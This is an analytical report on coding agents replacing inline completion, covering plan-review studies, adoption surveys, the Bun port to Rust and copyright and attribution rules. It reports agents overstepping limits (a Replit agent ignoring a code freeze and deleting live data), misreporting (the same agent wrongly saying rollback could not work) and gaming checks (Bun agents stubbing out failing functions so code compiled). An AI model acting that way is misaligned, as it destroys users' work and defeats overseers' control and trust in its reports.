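In February 2026, Cursor released a version without the setting that let users turn off automatic acceptance of edits on commit. Its support staff confirmed in *"Auto Accept on commit" setting removed / cannot be disabled* that a commit now accepted all pending edits, and advised users to review the changes in Git first. Any rise in automatic acceptance around that time could therefore be partly due to the software rather than a change in users' habits. Gergely instead links the rise to the release of more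 capable models. Both explanations are possible, and no published data distinguishes between them.

In *Cursor Keeps Auto-Accepting Its Own Changes* (2026), some users objected strongly to the new version. One called the review step the main reason for using Cursor, and several went back to an older version. Another began comparing the files after every agent run, because nothing showed afterwards which edits a person had approved. These complaints come from people annoyed enough to post, so we can't tell from them how common careful review is. But they show that even someone who reads every edit can leave a record of edits accepted without a click.

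Cursor's figures on parallel work are easier to interpret. Hollick's *The asymmetry of token consumption* reports that over four weeks, 86.6% of Cursor's most engaged users opened a new chat while one agent was already working, and 40.4% did so while two or more were. Among users between the median and the top tenth, the shares were 25.2% and 3.1%. The figures count anyone who did this at least once in the four weeks, so they show how many people have worked this way but not how often.

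A person with three agents running can't follow all three closely, so interrupting them becomes less useful and more depends on the final review. There is also more to review. Cursor reports that the number of AI edits per developer has nearly tripled since the first week of January 2026, and that the median pull request has more than doubled in size. *Waypoint* cites a long-term study in which reviewers who saw more pull requests from agents approved more of them and wrote fewer comments on individual lines. Better pull requests or fading attention could explain that trend. Either way, review time already limits how much finished software agents can add.

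### The Replit database

Programmers can reverse most of what an agent does. In Anthropic's February sample of actions by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But an agent may take hundreds of actions in one task, and a single mistake can be serious, as it was in a well-documented case from July 2025.

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from requests in ordinary language. He declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. According to SaaStr, the agent changed code during the freeze despite eleven warnings in capital letters. SFist (2025) reported that the agent also had instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

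At the time, a Replit app used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. After some database queries returned nothing, the agent ran commands that deleted the live records of 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies. Its later messages described this as panic and a "catastrophic failure", according to Fortune (2025). Those messages can't establish why the agent ran the commands, because a model can produce a convincing explanation without a reliable record of what caused its behaviour.

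The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore the data. Lemkin eventually tried it and wrote that "the rollback did work", in a post quoted by LatestLY. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, which may only mean that Lemkin started it without the agent. A user who believed the agent might have lost the data permanently. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statement.

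Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered a refund. Within days, Replit began separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on an app could no longer reach customer data by default. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that this separation started as a beta version and was due to reach all users within weeks. Masad also promised simpler recovery and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without changing any code. Replit also gave the agent access to the company's documentation so that it could describe the recovery tools correctly.

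The freeze failed because it was only an instruction in the agent's prompt, and even though it was repeated in capitals, nothing in the software enforced it. Separate databases work even if the agent ignores its instructions and nobody is watching. SaaStr noted that users still could not enforce a true code freeze after the changes, since the agent could edit code whenever it was outside the planning mode.

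Even a successful rollback also removes the user's own edits, other database changes and the conversation with the agent since the chosen point, according to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack. Lemkin's case shows that a person can give clear instructions, repeat them and still have no control over the action that matters. We can't tell from one incident how often agents cause such damage, and most of the details come from Lemkin and his company, although Masad confirmed the deletion.

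### Checking the plan

A plan lets people object before the agent has changed anything. It also covers the kind of decisions they already tend to make. In the sessions Anthropic studied, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they treat the two differently.

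Users also reject a plan to ask for a small change or more detail, so the 39% doesn't show how often they found a fault. Rates also vary between tools. *Waypoint* cites a trial of another system in which engineers approved 82% of the plans.

People sometimes approve plans without reading them closely. For *Waypoint*, researchers at the Technical University of Munich interviewed ten people who work with software. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or approved them without checking, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another barely reviewed the code because they had already seen the plan. A third said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

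The researchers then built Waypoint, a tool that makes plans easier to question. The agent must list its assumptions and the evidence for each, its main decisions and the alternatives it rejected, and the checks that will show whether each part is finished. The developer can comment on any line, reject an assumption or add a check. For `fetch_page`, the plan might list the assumption that both callers can handle a `ConnectionError` and mark it as unsupported because the agent has not read either caller. The programmer would then see this open question, which the agent's final report left out.

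Sixteen developers, most with at most five years of professional experience, each planned two new features for a bookmark manager they had never seen. They used Waypoint for one and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other.

| Measure | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Separate comments and requests | 54 | 83 |
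| Requests for tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to the program's behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| Feeling of control, out of 5 | 3.25 | 4.13 |
| Willingness to let the agent proceed, out of 5 | 3.38 | 3.88 |

Developers asked for 21 revisions with each tool, so the number of rounds does not explain the longer reviews. With Waypoint, they made more comments, and more of their comments were about what the program should do and how to verify it. Even so, developers made no comments or requests in seven of the 32 sessions.

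With Waypoint, the developers became more willing to let the agent proceed, although they did no better on a short quiz about the code base and their own plan. That willingness may be reasonable, since they had asked for more tests and seen more of the agent's assumptions. But a well-organised plan can look more trustworthy than it is. *Waypoint* cites an earlier study of everyday tasks in which reading a plausible plan increased misplaced trust in the agent.

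### Whether agents follow the plan

Approving a plan gives a person control only if the agent carries it out. *Waypoint* summarises a study by Liu and colleagues of 16,991 agent runs, in which agents often departed from the plans they were given. Suitable plans helped agents fix more problems, but poor plans led to worse results than no plan. A developer who approves a bad plan without reading it may therefore get worse results than one who lets the agent start without a plan.

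*Waypoint* tested whether agents followed the developers' requests. The researchers had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans without further help, then checked 51 requests that had entered the plans, such as keeping deleted bookmarks for 30 days. The agents followed 31 of 33 requests in the Waypoint plans (94%) and 11 of 18 in the ordinary plans (61%). In six of the seven failures with ordinary plans, the agent skipped tests, final checks or step-by-step delivery that the plan had promised.

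The difference is large, but it may not come from better review. Waypoint also had the agents check each requirement as they worked and record the evidence, which could have improved their results no matter who wrote the plan. The 51 requests came from only 13 people, and the requests in the two groups differed. The Waypoint runs also took longer (21.7 minutes against 15.0) and cost more on average ($4.15 against $3.29).

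The researchers also tested the features that the developers had requested. All 32 versions passed, as did 16 that agents had built without a plan. One of the passing versions included only the server code, without the planned changes to the website and mobile app. A developer who had approved that plan and looked only at the test results would have believed the feature was complete.

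## Why agents overtook completion

An agent's work takes longer to check than a completion, yet developers adopted agents widely within about a year. Cursor, which offers both in one editor, published the most direct comparison. In March 2025, Tab, its completion feature, had 2.5 times as many users as its agent. By early 2026, the agent had twice as many users as Tab, according to InfoQ's *Cursor 3 Introduces Agent-First Interface, Moving beyond the IDE Model* (2026).

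These are numbers of users, not amounts of code, and the ratio could reverse without anyone giving up completion. gu-log (2026), a blog that summarised Cursor's announcement, adds that agent use grew 15-fold in a year. Suppose Cursor had 100 agent users and 250 Tab users in March 2025. If the number of agent users grew 15-fold to 1,500, the new ratio of two agent users to each Tab user would mean 750 Tab users a year later, three times as many as before. But "use" may mean requests, in which case the number of agent users could have grown much less. The number of Tab users fell only if the number of agent users grew less than fivefold, and the published figures don't show whether that happened.

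Cursor also encouraged people to use the agent by making it the default mode in February 2025, according to Sacra's *Cursor Shifts to Agentic IDE*. The change came just before the first count, so it can't easily explain a reversal over the following year, although some users may have taken months to change their habits.

### What the surveys count

JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* reports that 90% of professional developers used agents at work at least weekly in mid-2026, and 68% used them daily. JetBrains sells code editors and AI tools. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), from the question-and-answer site for programmers, found much lower use a few weeks earlier. An older figure comes from DORA, a Google research programme, whose 2025 results appear in TechRepublic's *Google DORA Research*. The three organisations asked different people about different things:

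| Survey | People | What counted as agent use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, 2025 | People who work on software | AI working autonomously in the background | 61% had never used it |
| Stack Overflow, April 2026 | 1,100 developers and other professionals | AI agents at work, for coding or anything else | 50% at least weekly, 59% at all |
| JetBrains, May–July 2026 | More than 15,000 professional developers | Local or cloud coding agents at work | 90% at least weekly |

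Differences in wording explain some of the gaps between surveys. DORA's *Survey Questions* lists "broad, coordinated code changes" made with AI as a separate category, so someone who worked with an interactive agent could truthfully answer that they had never used agent mode. The gap between the two 2026 surveys is harder to explain. Only 51% of Stack Overflow's full-stack developers used agents at least weekly, so the inclusion of other professions does not account for its lower figure. JetBrains had a much larger sample and weighted it by region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with its own products, which makes its figure the better estimate for professional developers. Even in Stack Overflow's survey, about half of respondents used agents at least weekly.

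None of these results measures how many people still use completion. The nearest figure is the share of Stack Overflow respondents who used only non-autonomous AI tools, which fell from 37% in 2025 to 16% in April 2026. That group includes people who used only chat and excludes anyone who used both completion and an agent. The share who used no AI rose from 14% to 21% between the same two surveys, which suggests that the samples were not fully comparable.

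Other records show how large agent use has become, but they don't allow a comparison with completion either. OpenAI reported more than 5 million weekly Codex users by June 2026, according to *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026). Agents often sign their commits and pull requests, whereas a completion usually leaves no trace once the programmer has pressed Tab. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) used these traces to estimate that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted agents, which had then been available for only a few months. *Agentic Very Much!* (2026) found that by June 2026 agents were ubiquitous in its sample of new projects.

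Estimates of the share of pull requests that involve agents vary with the method. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* found a visible sign of an agent in 21% of 1,805 recent public pull requests in November 2026. EconoTimes had reported a share of more than 40% for all of GitHub in September. Amplifying's figure is about half that, probably because many agents leave no public sign. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, puts the share at 48% in the companies that use AI most.

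### Amp drops completion while others keep it

Amp, which makes a coding agent, released a completion feature in June 2025 and soon announced in *Tab, Tab, Dead* that the feature would stop working after January 2026. At the time of the announcement, Amp's agent was writing 90% of the code the company shipped, and Amp regarded completion as a product of a time when everyone expected people to write most code. Some of its customers had gone days without opening an editor and still shipped code. Amp also said it had to choose what to work on.

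This is good evidence of how Amp's own developers work, but people who build agents are likely to use them more than most developers do. In the announcement, Amp also recommended Cursor, Copilot and Zed to customers who still needed completion.

All three kept working on completion. GitHub and the VS Code team continued to update Copilot's suggestions through 2025 and 2026. In February 2026, Zed's *Choose Your Edit Prediction Provider* (2026) announced that users could choose among models from several companies or run one on their own computers. Running a model locally had been one of the features Zed's users requested most.

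A user on Cursor's forum asked whether the company had abandoned Tab, since its latest post on the subject, by Jackson and colleagues, was from September 2025. In the thread, *Is autocomplete (Tab) being developed or planned further?*, Cursor's staff replied that Tab was still improving. They recommended agents for larger tasks and Tab for careful local edits, and said most users used both. That is hard to reconcile with Cursor's published ratio of two agent users to every Tab user, which would allow at most half of all users to use both. Cursor must therefore have counted users differently or at a different time.

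Some developers still prefer completion. In *Cursor going full vibe coding*, a user said they had paid $20 a month mainly for Tab and would lose interest in Cursor without it. The user who asked about Tab's future argued that serious projects will still need people who understand the code, and that completion is the best assistant for those people. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ complained that Cursor's agent interface "makes you lose any connection to your code". These comments explain why some people value completion, but we can't tell from forum posts how common that view is.

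### Explanations for the switch

No published experiment appears to have tested why developers switched. The best-supported explanation is that models became more capable. In Latent Space's *Cursor's Third Era*, an interview from early 2026, a Cursor employee said that Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3 brought step changes in how well a model could work out the details of a task alone. According to gu-log's summary of Cursor's announcement, habits changed slowly during the summer of 2025 and rapidly around the releases of Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3 and Cursor's own Composer 1.5. Demirer and colleagues provide support from outside Cursor, finding that Claude Code users' output rose sharply after Opus 4.5.

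Better models can't be the whole explanation, because Robbes and colleagues found substantial adoption of agents before Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3 existed. Newer models also had only a modest effect on finished code at first. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* reports that AI's average share of merged code rose from 22% to 27.4% in one quarter, less than DX had expected after the model releases of late 2025. A direct test would give people the same tool with either an older or a newer model and record how often they chose the agent over completion.

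Training on tasks that software can check probably helped produce those better models, so it is not a rival explanation. If it also influenced where agents spread, adoption should have been faster in projects with good tests, but nobody appears to have measured this.

Direct evidence shows that agents can reduce effort, but not that this made people switch. Students in Chen and colleagues' experiment found the agent less tiring than Copilot, yet tended to prefer to keep using Copilot. METR's early-2025 trial suggests that a tool can feel worthwhile without being faster. Other programmers find agents more tiring. One commenter quoted by InfoQ said reviewing code, rewording prompts and switching between tasks was "so mentally taxing" that they could hardly concentrate.

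Agents also opened programming to people who could not have used completion, which helps only someone who knows roughly what to type. Stack Overflow found that Lovable and Replit, which build apps from written descriptions, had each risen by 22 percentage points in usage since its 2025 survey, although its text and chart give different figures for the current level. Newcomers could have raised Cursor's ratio even if no programmers gave up completion. But they can't account for the 90% that JetBrains found, because its survey counted only people who program as part of jobs such as developer, data scientist or tester.

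Agents also allow parallel work, since a programmer can start several agents but can accept completions in only one place at a time. Heavy users do this most. On 29 June 2026, 81% of Cursor's power users used subagents, which are helpers that an agent can direct, compared with 15% of users in the middle band. Most people seem to have adopted agents without working this way, since 69% of Stack Overflow's respondents used a single agent. Parallel work may therefore be a better explanation for why a few people produce so much code than for why most people switched to agents.

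An agent also doesn't tie its user to one editor. Claude Code began as a command-line tool, and Truell and Asif describe starting Cursor's agents from a phone or the chat program Slack. JetBrains found that the share of developers using Claude Code at work rose from 18% in January 2026 to 39% in mid-2026, while Cursor's share fell from 18% to 12%. Independence from an editor may have contributed to this shift, but that is untested, and developers may have chosen Claude Code for its models or its price. Claude's agent also runs inside JetBrains' editors, and many Cursor users took up agents without leaving Cursor.

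Companies also have a financial reason to promote agents. An agent reads a lot of code before it writes any, and Gergely estimates in *Interesting AI coding stats from Cursor* that this input accounts for about 70% of the cost of Cursor's agents. Jellyfish puts AI spending for top users at $813 a month, while Copilot cost $10 a month when it offered only completion. Amplifying lists Cursor's reported annualised revenue as $4 billion in June 2026, but the total doesn't show how much came from agents or how much Cursor paid for the models.

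This motive could explain why companies made agents prominent, but there is no direct evidence that it changed what developers chose. JetBrains found that 7% of developers used OpenCode, an open-source agent without a large company behind it, so at least some of the demand didn't depend on heavy promotion.

### Porting Bun to Rust

The rewrite of Bun in the Rust language shows what agents made possible that completion had not. Bun is a program for running JavaScript outside a browser. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers must manage memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler catches many such mistakes, but Bun had grown to 535,496 lines of Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to port it by hand.

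Agents completed the port in 11 days in May 2026, for about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of the company's Fable 5 model. Anthropic therefore has an interest in the story, but others can check parts of it. Willison (2026), another programmer, looked inside an installed copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun newer than the latest public release, which supports Sumner's statement that Claude Code already used the port.

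The task suited agents because the old program specified what the new one had to do. For each function, an agent could read the Zig code and write Rust that behaved the same way. A faithful port of the original `fetch_page` would keep its endless loop. A request to limit the retries is less complete, because it doesn't specify what should happen after the last failure.

The agents could also check their work. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they worked with either version, and they ran more than a million checks on each of the three systems for which Sumner gives figures. The Rust compiler also gave the agents a list of errors to fix, about 16,000 at one stage. Gergely concludes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a similar project would need strong tests, a motivated engineer who knows the code very well and a willingness to spend heavily on models. He quotes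 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who thought the port confirmed that Fable is best at "hard, focused tasks with clear reward functions".

Sumner made the main planning decisions before the agents wrote any Rust: to port everything at once, keep the existing structure and behaviour, and leave improvements for later. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude recorded the results in a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data should remain in memory. Sumner read both sets of instructions and tried the method on three of the 1,448 Zig files before starting the full run.

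At the busiest times, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One agent wrote or fixed a piece of code, two others reviewed it for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

During the run, Sumner mostly read the agents' output and changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Two minutes into the full run, agents began running Git commands that set aside or discarded one another's changes, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, when told to make the code compile, the agents replaced functions that caused errors with empty versions. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds, and Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it. Written instructions were not enough to control tests that could use up the computer's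 memory, so Sumner had the operating system enforce limits, but the computer still crashed several times.

Before merging the port, Sumner confirmed that the tests had actually run and compared much of the Rust with the original Zig. The final change added 1,009,272 lines in 11 days, an average of about 64 a minute, which was too many to read in that time. Sumner controlled the method and the standard for when the port was finished, but had to rely on agents and tests for most individual lines.

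The team could not have done this port with completion. If each accepted suggestion had added three lines, the port would have required about 336,000 presses of Tab, or one every 2.8 seconds around the clock for 11 days. A completion model also doesn't run the compiler or the tests, so a person would have had to run them and find where to fix each error. A port by hand would have taken a year, and completion might have shortened that, but the team could not stop other work on Bun for so long. Sumner writes that the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the same kinds of bugs indefinitely. Some of the growth in agent use may therefore come from work that nobody would have attempted with completion.

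According to Sumner, the new version fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig release. The port also introduced 19 known bugs, which the team has since fixed. One arose because Zig always runs the code inside a certain check, while Rust removes its similar-looking check from the released program. The port had left a necessary step inside the check, so a feature worked during development but failed for some users.

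Another fault arose because an agent had replaced the original value of 2,048 with a temporary value of 64, which nobody changed before the merge. This reduced the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects. The code had compiled, gone through review by two agents and passed every test.

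## Who counts as the author in copyright law and project rules

Sumner directed the agents that wrote Bun's million new lines of Rust but typed very little of the code. Copyright law determines whether anyone can stop others from copying those lines. Open-source projects' own rules, not copyright law, determine whose name goes on the commits and who has to fix the bugs.

### The human author in US law

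In the United States, only a human can be the author of a copyrighted work. The leading case on AI is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, about an image that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler's AI system produced. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, Thaler's 2019 application described the image as "Created autonomously by machine", listed the system as the sole author and named Thaler only as the copyright owner. The Copyright Office refused to register the image.

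A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025. IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Human Authorship Requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) quotes the court's conclusion that the Copyright Act "is best read as making humanity a necessary condition for authorship". One reason was that many of the Act's rules make sense only for people, such as the rule that copyright normally lasts until 70 years after the author's death. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026, as Bomboy reported in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026), and this left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

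Thaler also argued that he himself was the author because he had built and used the system, but he raised this too late for the court to consider. The case therefore doesn't show how much a person must contribute when working with AI, which is what matters for most code.

In a January 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that copyright can protect AI output only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements" (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). Expressive elements are the choices of wording, form or structure that distinguish one version of an idea from another. Copyright never covers the idea itself. The report is the agency's interpretation of the law, and a court could disagree with it.

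Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability* explains that a person who uses AI only as an aid keeps the copyright in their own work. But a prompt alone does not make its writer the author of the output. The U.S. Copyright Office used an image of a cat in a robe as an example. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the image followed the prompt, but the prompt had not specified the cat's breed, pose or expression, the clothes under the robe, or a human hand that didn't belong there. The Office concluded that prompts do not give people enough control over how the system turns a prompt into a result.

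The Office also rejected the argument that revising a prompt many times makes the user an author. It compared this to rolling dice again, since the user gets more results to choose from but no more control over each one. It acknowledged that later technology might give users enough control through prompts.

People can also claim authorship through work they give the system. Their copyright covers any part of that work that remains recognisable in the output. Bun may be an example, because the port deliberately kept the old program's structure. Where people created that structure, they may still have a claim to it in the Rust version.

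People can also select, arrange or modify what the system produces. The Copyright Office's registration guidance, quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), lets an applicant claim the human-written parts of a mixed work and the creative arrangement of the whole. Anyone can still copy the AI-written parts individually.

*Allen v. Perlmutter* may test the rule on prompts. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, and reported entering at least 624 prompts. The U.S. Copyright Office refused to register the picture because Allen would not exclude the parts that Midjourney had generated, and Allen sued. According to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, Allen compares using Midjourney to using a camera, while the Office argues that he is claiming expression that Midjourney created. The Office asked the court for judgment in its *Defendants'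 Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment*, filed on 16 January 2026. Law360's record of the case through that month lists no ruling.

Prompting a model is partly like using a camera, since photographers don't draw the scene either. But photographers choose the position, framing and moment, and can usually see what the picture will contain before they take it. A prompt that leaves most of the comparable choices to the model gives its writer much less control. Very detailed prompts are harder to judge, and programmers sometimes write ones that specify nearly every name and step.

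### A different rule in the United Kingdom

British law can recognise an author even when no human created the work. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work", and copyright lasts for 50 years. The rule covers literary works, which under the Act include computer programs.

A programmer who gives an agent a one-line request might therefore own the resulting code in Britain but not in the United States. The company that built the agent could also argue that it made the necessary arrangements. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games*, a 2006 video game case, an English court treated the game's developer as the author of the images on the screen, not the player whose moves produced them. A programmer usually contributes more to an agent's code than a player does to a game's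 images, but the case shows that operating the software may not be enough to make someone the author.

The British rule is also hard to reconcile with the requirement that a literary work be original. Courts have taken originality to mean that a work reflects its author's own creative choices, and it is unclear how a work without a human author could do that. The government consulted in December 2024 on abolishing the rule.

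### Three ways to write the retry limit

No US court appears to have ruled on who owns the copyright in AI-written code, if anyone does. *Thaler* and *Allen* both concern images, and the programmers' lawsuit against GitHub over Copilot is about copying existing code. The following analysis considers how the Copyright Office's criteria might apply to `fetch_page`.

Code is harder to protect than pictures. Copyright doesn't cover what a program does, and if there are only a few sensible ways to write something, it may not cover the wording either. There are few sensible ways to write a loop in Python that stops after three attempts, so even a programmer who typed all seven lines of the function might have no copyright in it. The three methods therefore matter more for a program of several thousand lines.

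When a programmer types `for attempt in` and accepts the inline completion `range(3):`, the accepted fragment is too short for copyright to protect, whoever wrote it, and accepting it does not affect the programmer's claim to the rest of the code. Accepting a whole ten-line function is different. The programmer selects the text by pressing Tab but does not determine its wording, much as an image generator's user picks one result from several. Someone who builds a long program this way could claim the lines they typed and any creative arrangement of the pieces, but they might have trouble proving which lines they typed.

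The programmer's one-sentence request to an agent describes behaviour and leaves the wording of the code to the agent, so the new lines probably have no author under the Office's view of prompts. Any protection for the function's older, human-written lines would remain. Agent users mostly keep planning decisions for themselves, but these do little to support a copyright claim because deciding what a program should do is not expression. A long specification that sets out the program's structure would support a stronger claim if the code clearly reproduced that structure.

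Suppose the programmer substantially rewrites the agent's version by splitting the function in two, adding waits that get longer after each failure, designing a new way to report errors and rewriting the test. Copyright could cover these changes if they are creative enough, but it would not extend to the lines the agent wrote and the programmer kept. Renaming a few variables would probably not be creative enough.

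Reviewing an agent's code would not make a programmer its author under the Copyright Office's criteria. A programmer who studies every line and changes nothing may have knowingly adopted all the agent's choices, but has contributed no expression.

### What SQLite accepts from agents

Some open-source projects have stricter rules about AI-written code than the law does. SQLite, a database engine built into many phones and web browsers, added *AGENTS.md*, a file of instructions for coding agents, in May 2026. The file includes the sentence "SQLite does not accept agentic code." Willison (2026), in *sqlite AGENTS.md*, noted that the developers had first written "does not (currently) accept" and then removed "(currently)".

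SQLite still accepts bug reports from agents if the reports include a test case that reproduces the fault, and it welcomes agents' patches (proposed changes) as demonstrations of a possible fix. SQLite's developers may study a good proposal and use its idea, but they write the final code themselves instead of accepting the agent's code.

The file gives no reason for the ban, but the project's licensing suggests one. SQLite is in the public domain, so nobody holds copyright in it, and its authors have signed affidavits giving up their rights. According to *Copyright Release for Contributions To SQLite* (Willison, 2025), the project's founder, Richard Hipp, explained in December 2025 that this paperwork keeps licensed code out of SQLite. A model may reproduce someone else's licensed code, and the person submitting it may be unable to tell, so AI-written code could be a problem for the project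 even though purely AI-written code might have no copyright to give up. Hipp made these remarks before the agent rule existed, so they do not establish why SQLite adopted it.

The rule also doesn't define "agentic code". It probably doesn't cover a programmer who accepts a few completions while writing a patch, but the file does not mention completion.

### Disclosure and responsibility in the Linux kernel

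The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, accepts AI-written code. Every contribution needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the submitter certifies that they have the right to contribute the code under the project's licence. *AI Coding Assistants*, in the kernel's documentation, prohibits agents from adding this line because only humans can legally make the certification. The person who adds it must review all the AI-written code and take full responsibility for the contribution.

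In early 2026, the kernel project also began asking contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag to patches made with AI. At first the tag named the agent and the model version. In July, Brauner (2026) proposed replacing the name with "LLM", for large language model, arguing that model names gave software companies free advertising and were of little use to reviewers. Konstantin Ryabitsev had experimented with tags such as "LLM [design, codegen, tests]", which would at least have distinguished help with the design from help with the code. Ryabitsev (2026) found it easy to teach an agent to add them.

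Contributors did not agree on what the tag should cover. One developer asked on the Linux kernel mailing list how much AI assistance required the tag, since it could apply both to a patch that a model wrote from one prompt and to one whose author had carefully reviewed the model's work.

In October, the kernel's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, agreed at their annual meeting to drop the tag. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that only 1,884 of 18,533 changes (about 10%) in the current development cycle carried it. One maintainer guessed that about 90% of contributors used language models. Contributors who use AI may not use it for every patch, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many people left the tag out. Some didn't know about the rule, and others feared a hostile reaction.

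Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, argued that the kernel project needed to set clear expectations, even if some people ignored them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied sarcastically that Pinchart should also give up compilers. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) summarises Torvalds' position as requiring developers to understand their code, whatever tools they use. That position is a good argument against banning AI but a weaker one against requiring disclosure, because reviewers can't tell from a patch whether its author understood it.

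Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, contributors should still be open about where their code came from, although the current rules no longer mention the disclosure tag. The headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) therefore overstates the change. Contributors can disclose the code's origin in the changelog, which becomes part of the permanent history, or in the cover letter that introduces a set of patches to reviewers. If a short series of prompts produced most of the code, they should include the prompts. Maintainers can reject work that its submitter cannot explain.

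These guidelines require disclosure when a tool wrote a meaningful amount of a contribution. This covers a function that a chatbot wrote, and a file that an assistant generated and a person later cleaned up. It could also cover an inline completion that supplies a whole function. The guidelines exclude "typing aids" such as completing a name or a common pattern, so nobody has to report accepting `range(3):`.

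The blog LPAR objects that dropping the tag will make Linux's licence, the GPL, unenforceable. The GPL lets people change and distribute the code if they pass on the same freedoms to others, and it relies on copyright to enforce that condition. LPAR argues that nobody can claim copyright in Linux if nobody can tell which parts a human wrote. The concern is reasonable for a new file that is mostly AI-written, but it is exaggerated for the kernel as a whole, because a company that copied the kernel would also copy decades of code written before these tools existed. The tag was also a poor record of which parts were human, since it appeared on only 10% of changes.

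### Kubernetes and other projects

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, requires contributors to disclose AI assistance but doesn't let them name an AI tool as co-author or add an "Assisted-by" line, according to a message on the Linux kernel mailing list. The sender wanted something similar for Linux, with the information available to reviewers but left out of the permanent history. This would help reviewers decide how closely to check a patch, but anyone investigating a fault years later would have to search old discussions for the disclosure.

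Other projects base their rules on how much a person took part. One sample policy from Scientific Python, a community of research software projects, allows AI-assisted work if a human directed the tool, reviewed every line and can explain the change. Contributors must also answer review comments themselves. Under such a policy, an agent could write all of the new `fetch_page` if the programmer did the checking that many agent users skip.

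### What a commit records

Besides the author's name, each commit has a message, and people and programs can add labelled lines, called trailers, at the end of it. If Claude wrote the retry limit and a programmer called Ana Costa submitted it, the message might be:

```text
Limit retries in fetch_page

Give up after three failed attempts and raise an error.

Co-authored-by: Claude (email address)
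Signed-off-by: Ana Costa (email address)
```

The "Co-authored-by" line in a commit message gives credit, and GitHub displays anyone it can identify from that line alongside the main author. Claude Code adds the line by default, but users can turn it off. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* describes how the developers of AutoGPT, an open-source project for building agents, could easily use the line to spot pull requests from Claude. Those pull requests were often written with too little knowledge of the project, so the developers wrote instructions for Claude.

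A trailer applies to the whole commit, so it can't show that Claude wrote the loop and Costa wrote the test. Agent Trace, an open specification that Cursor published in early 2026, lets a tool record whether a person, an AI or both contributed each range of lines, name the model and link to the conversation. A record might label the seven lines of `fetch_page` as AI-written and link to the request that specified three attempts. The specification expressly excludes legal ownership, and a label of "mixed" would not show who made which choice.

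Completions usually leave no record in Git because the editor inserts them as ordinary text before Git compares versions of the file. An agent often makes the commit itself, so it can add its own trailer to the commit message. An editor could save a record of every accepted completion, but it would have to update that record whenever the programmer changed the text.

### Copyright, credit and responsibility for defects

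US law requires a human author, so Claude gets no copyright from being named as co-author, and Costa doesn't become the legal author of the lines Claude wrote by leaving it out. Even when Costa writes code by hand, her employer may own it, because US law normally treats the employer as the author of work that an employee creates as part of the job.

A person can truthfully add a "Signed-off-by" line to code that someone else wrote if they have the right to submit it. By signing, they also accept responsibility for reviewing and defending the code, as the kernel project requires, even when it doesn't feel like theirs. They are responsible mainly to the other developers. The GPL disclaims any warranty, so a company whose server fails because of a kernel bug usually can't use the licence to claim damages from the person who signed the patch.

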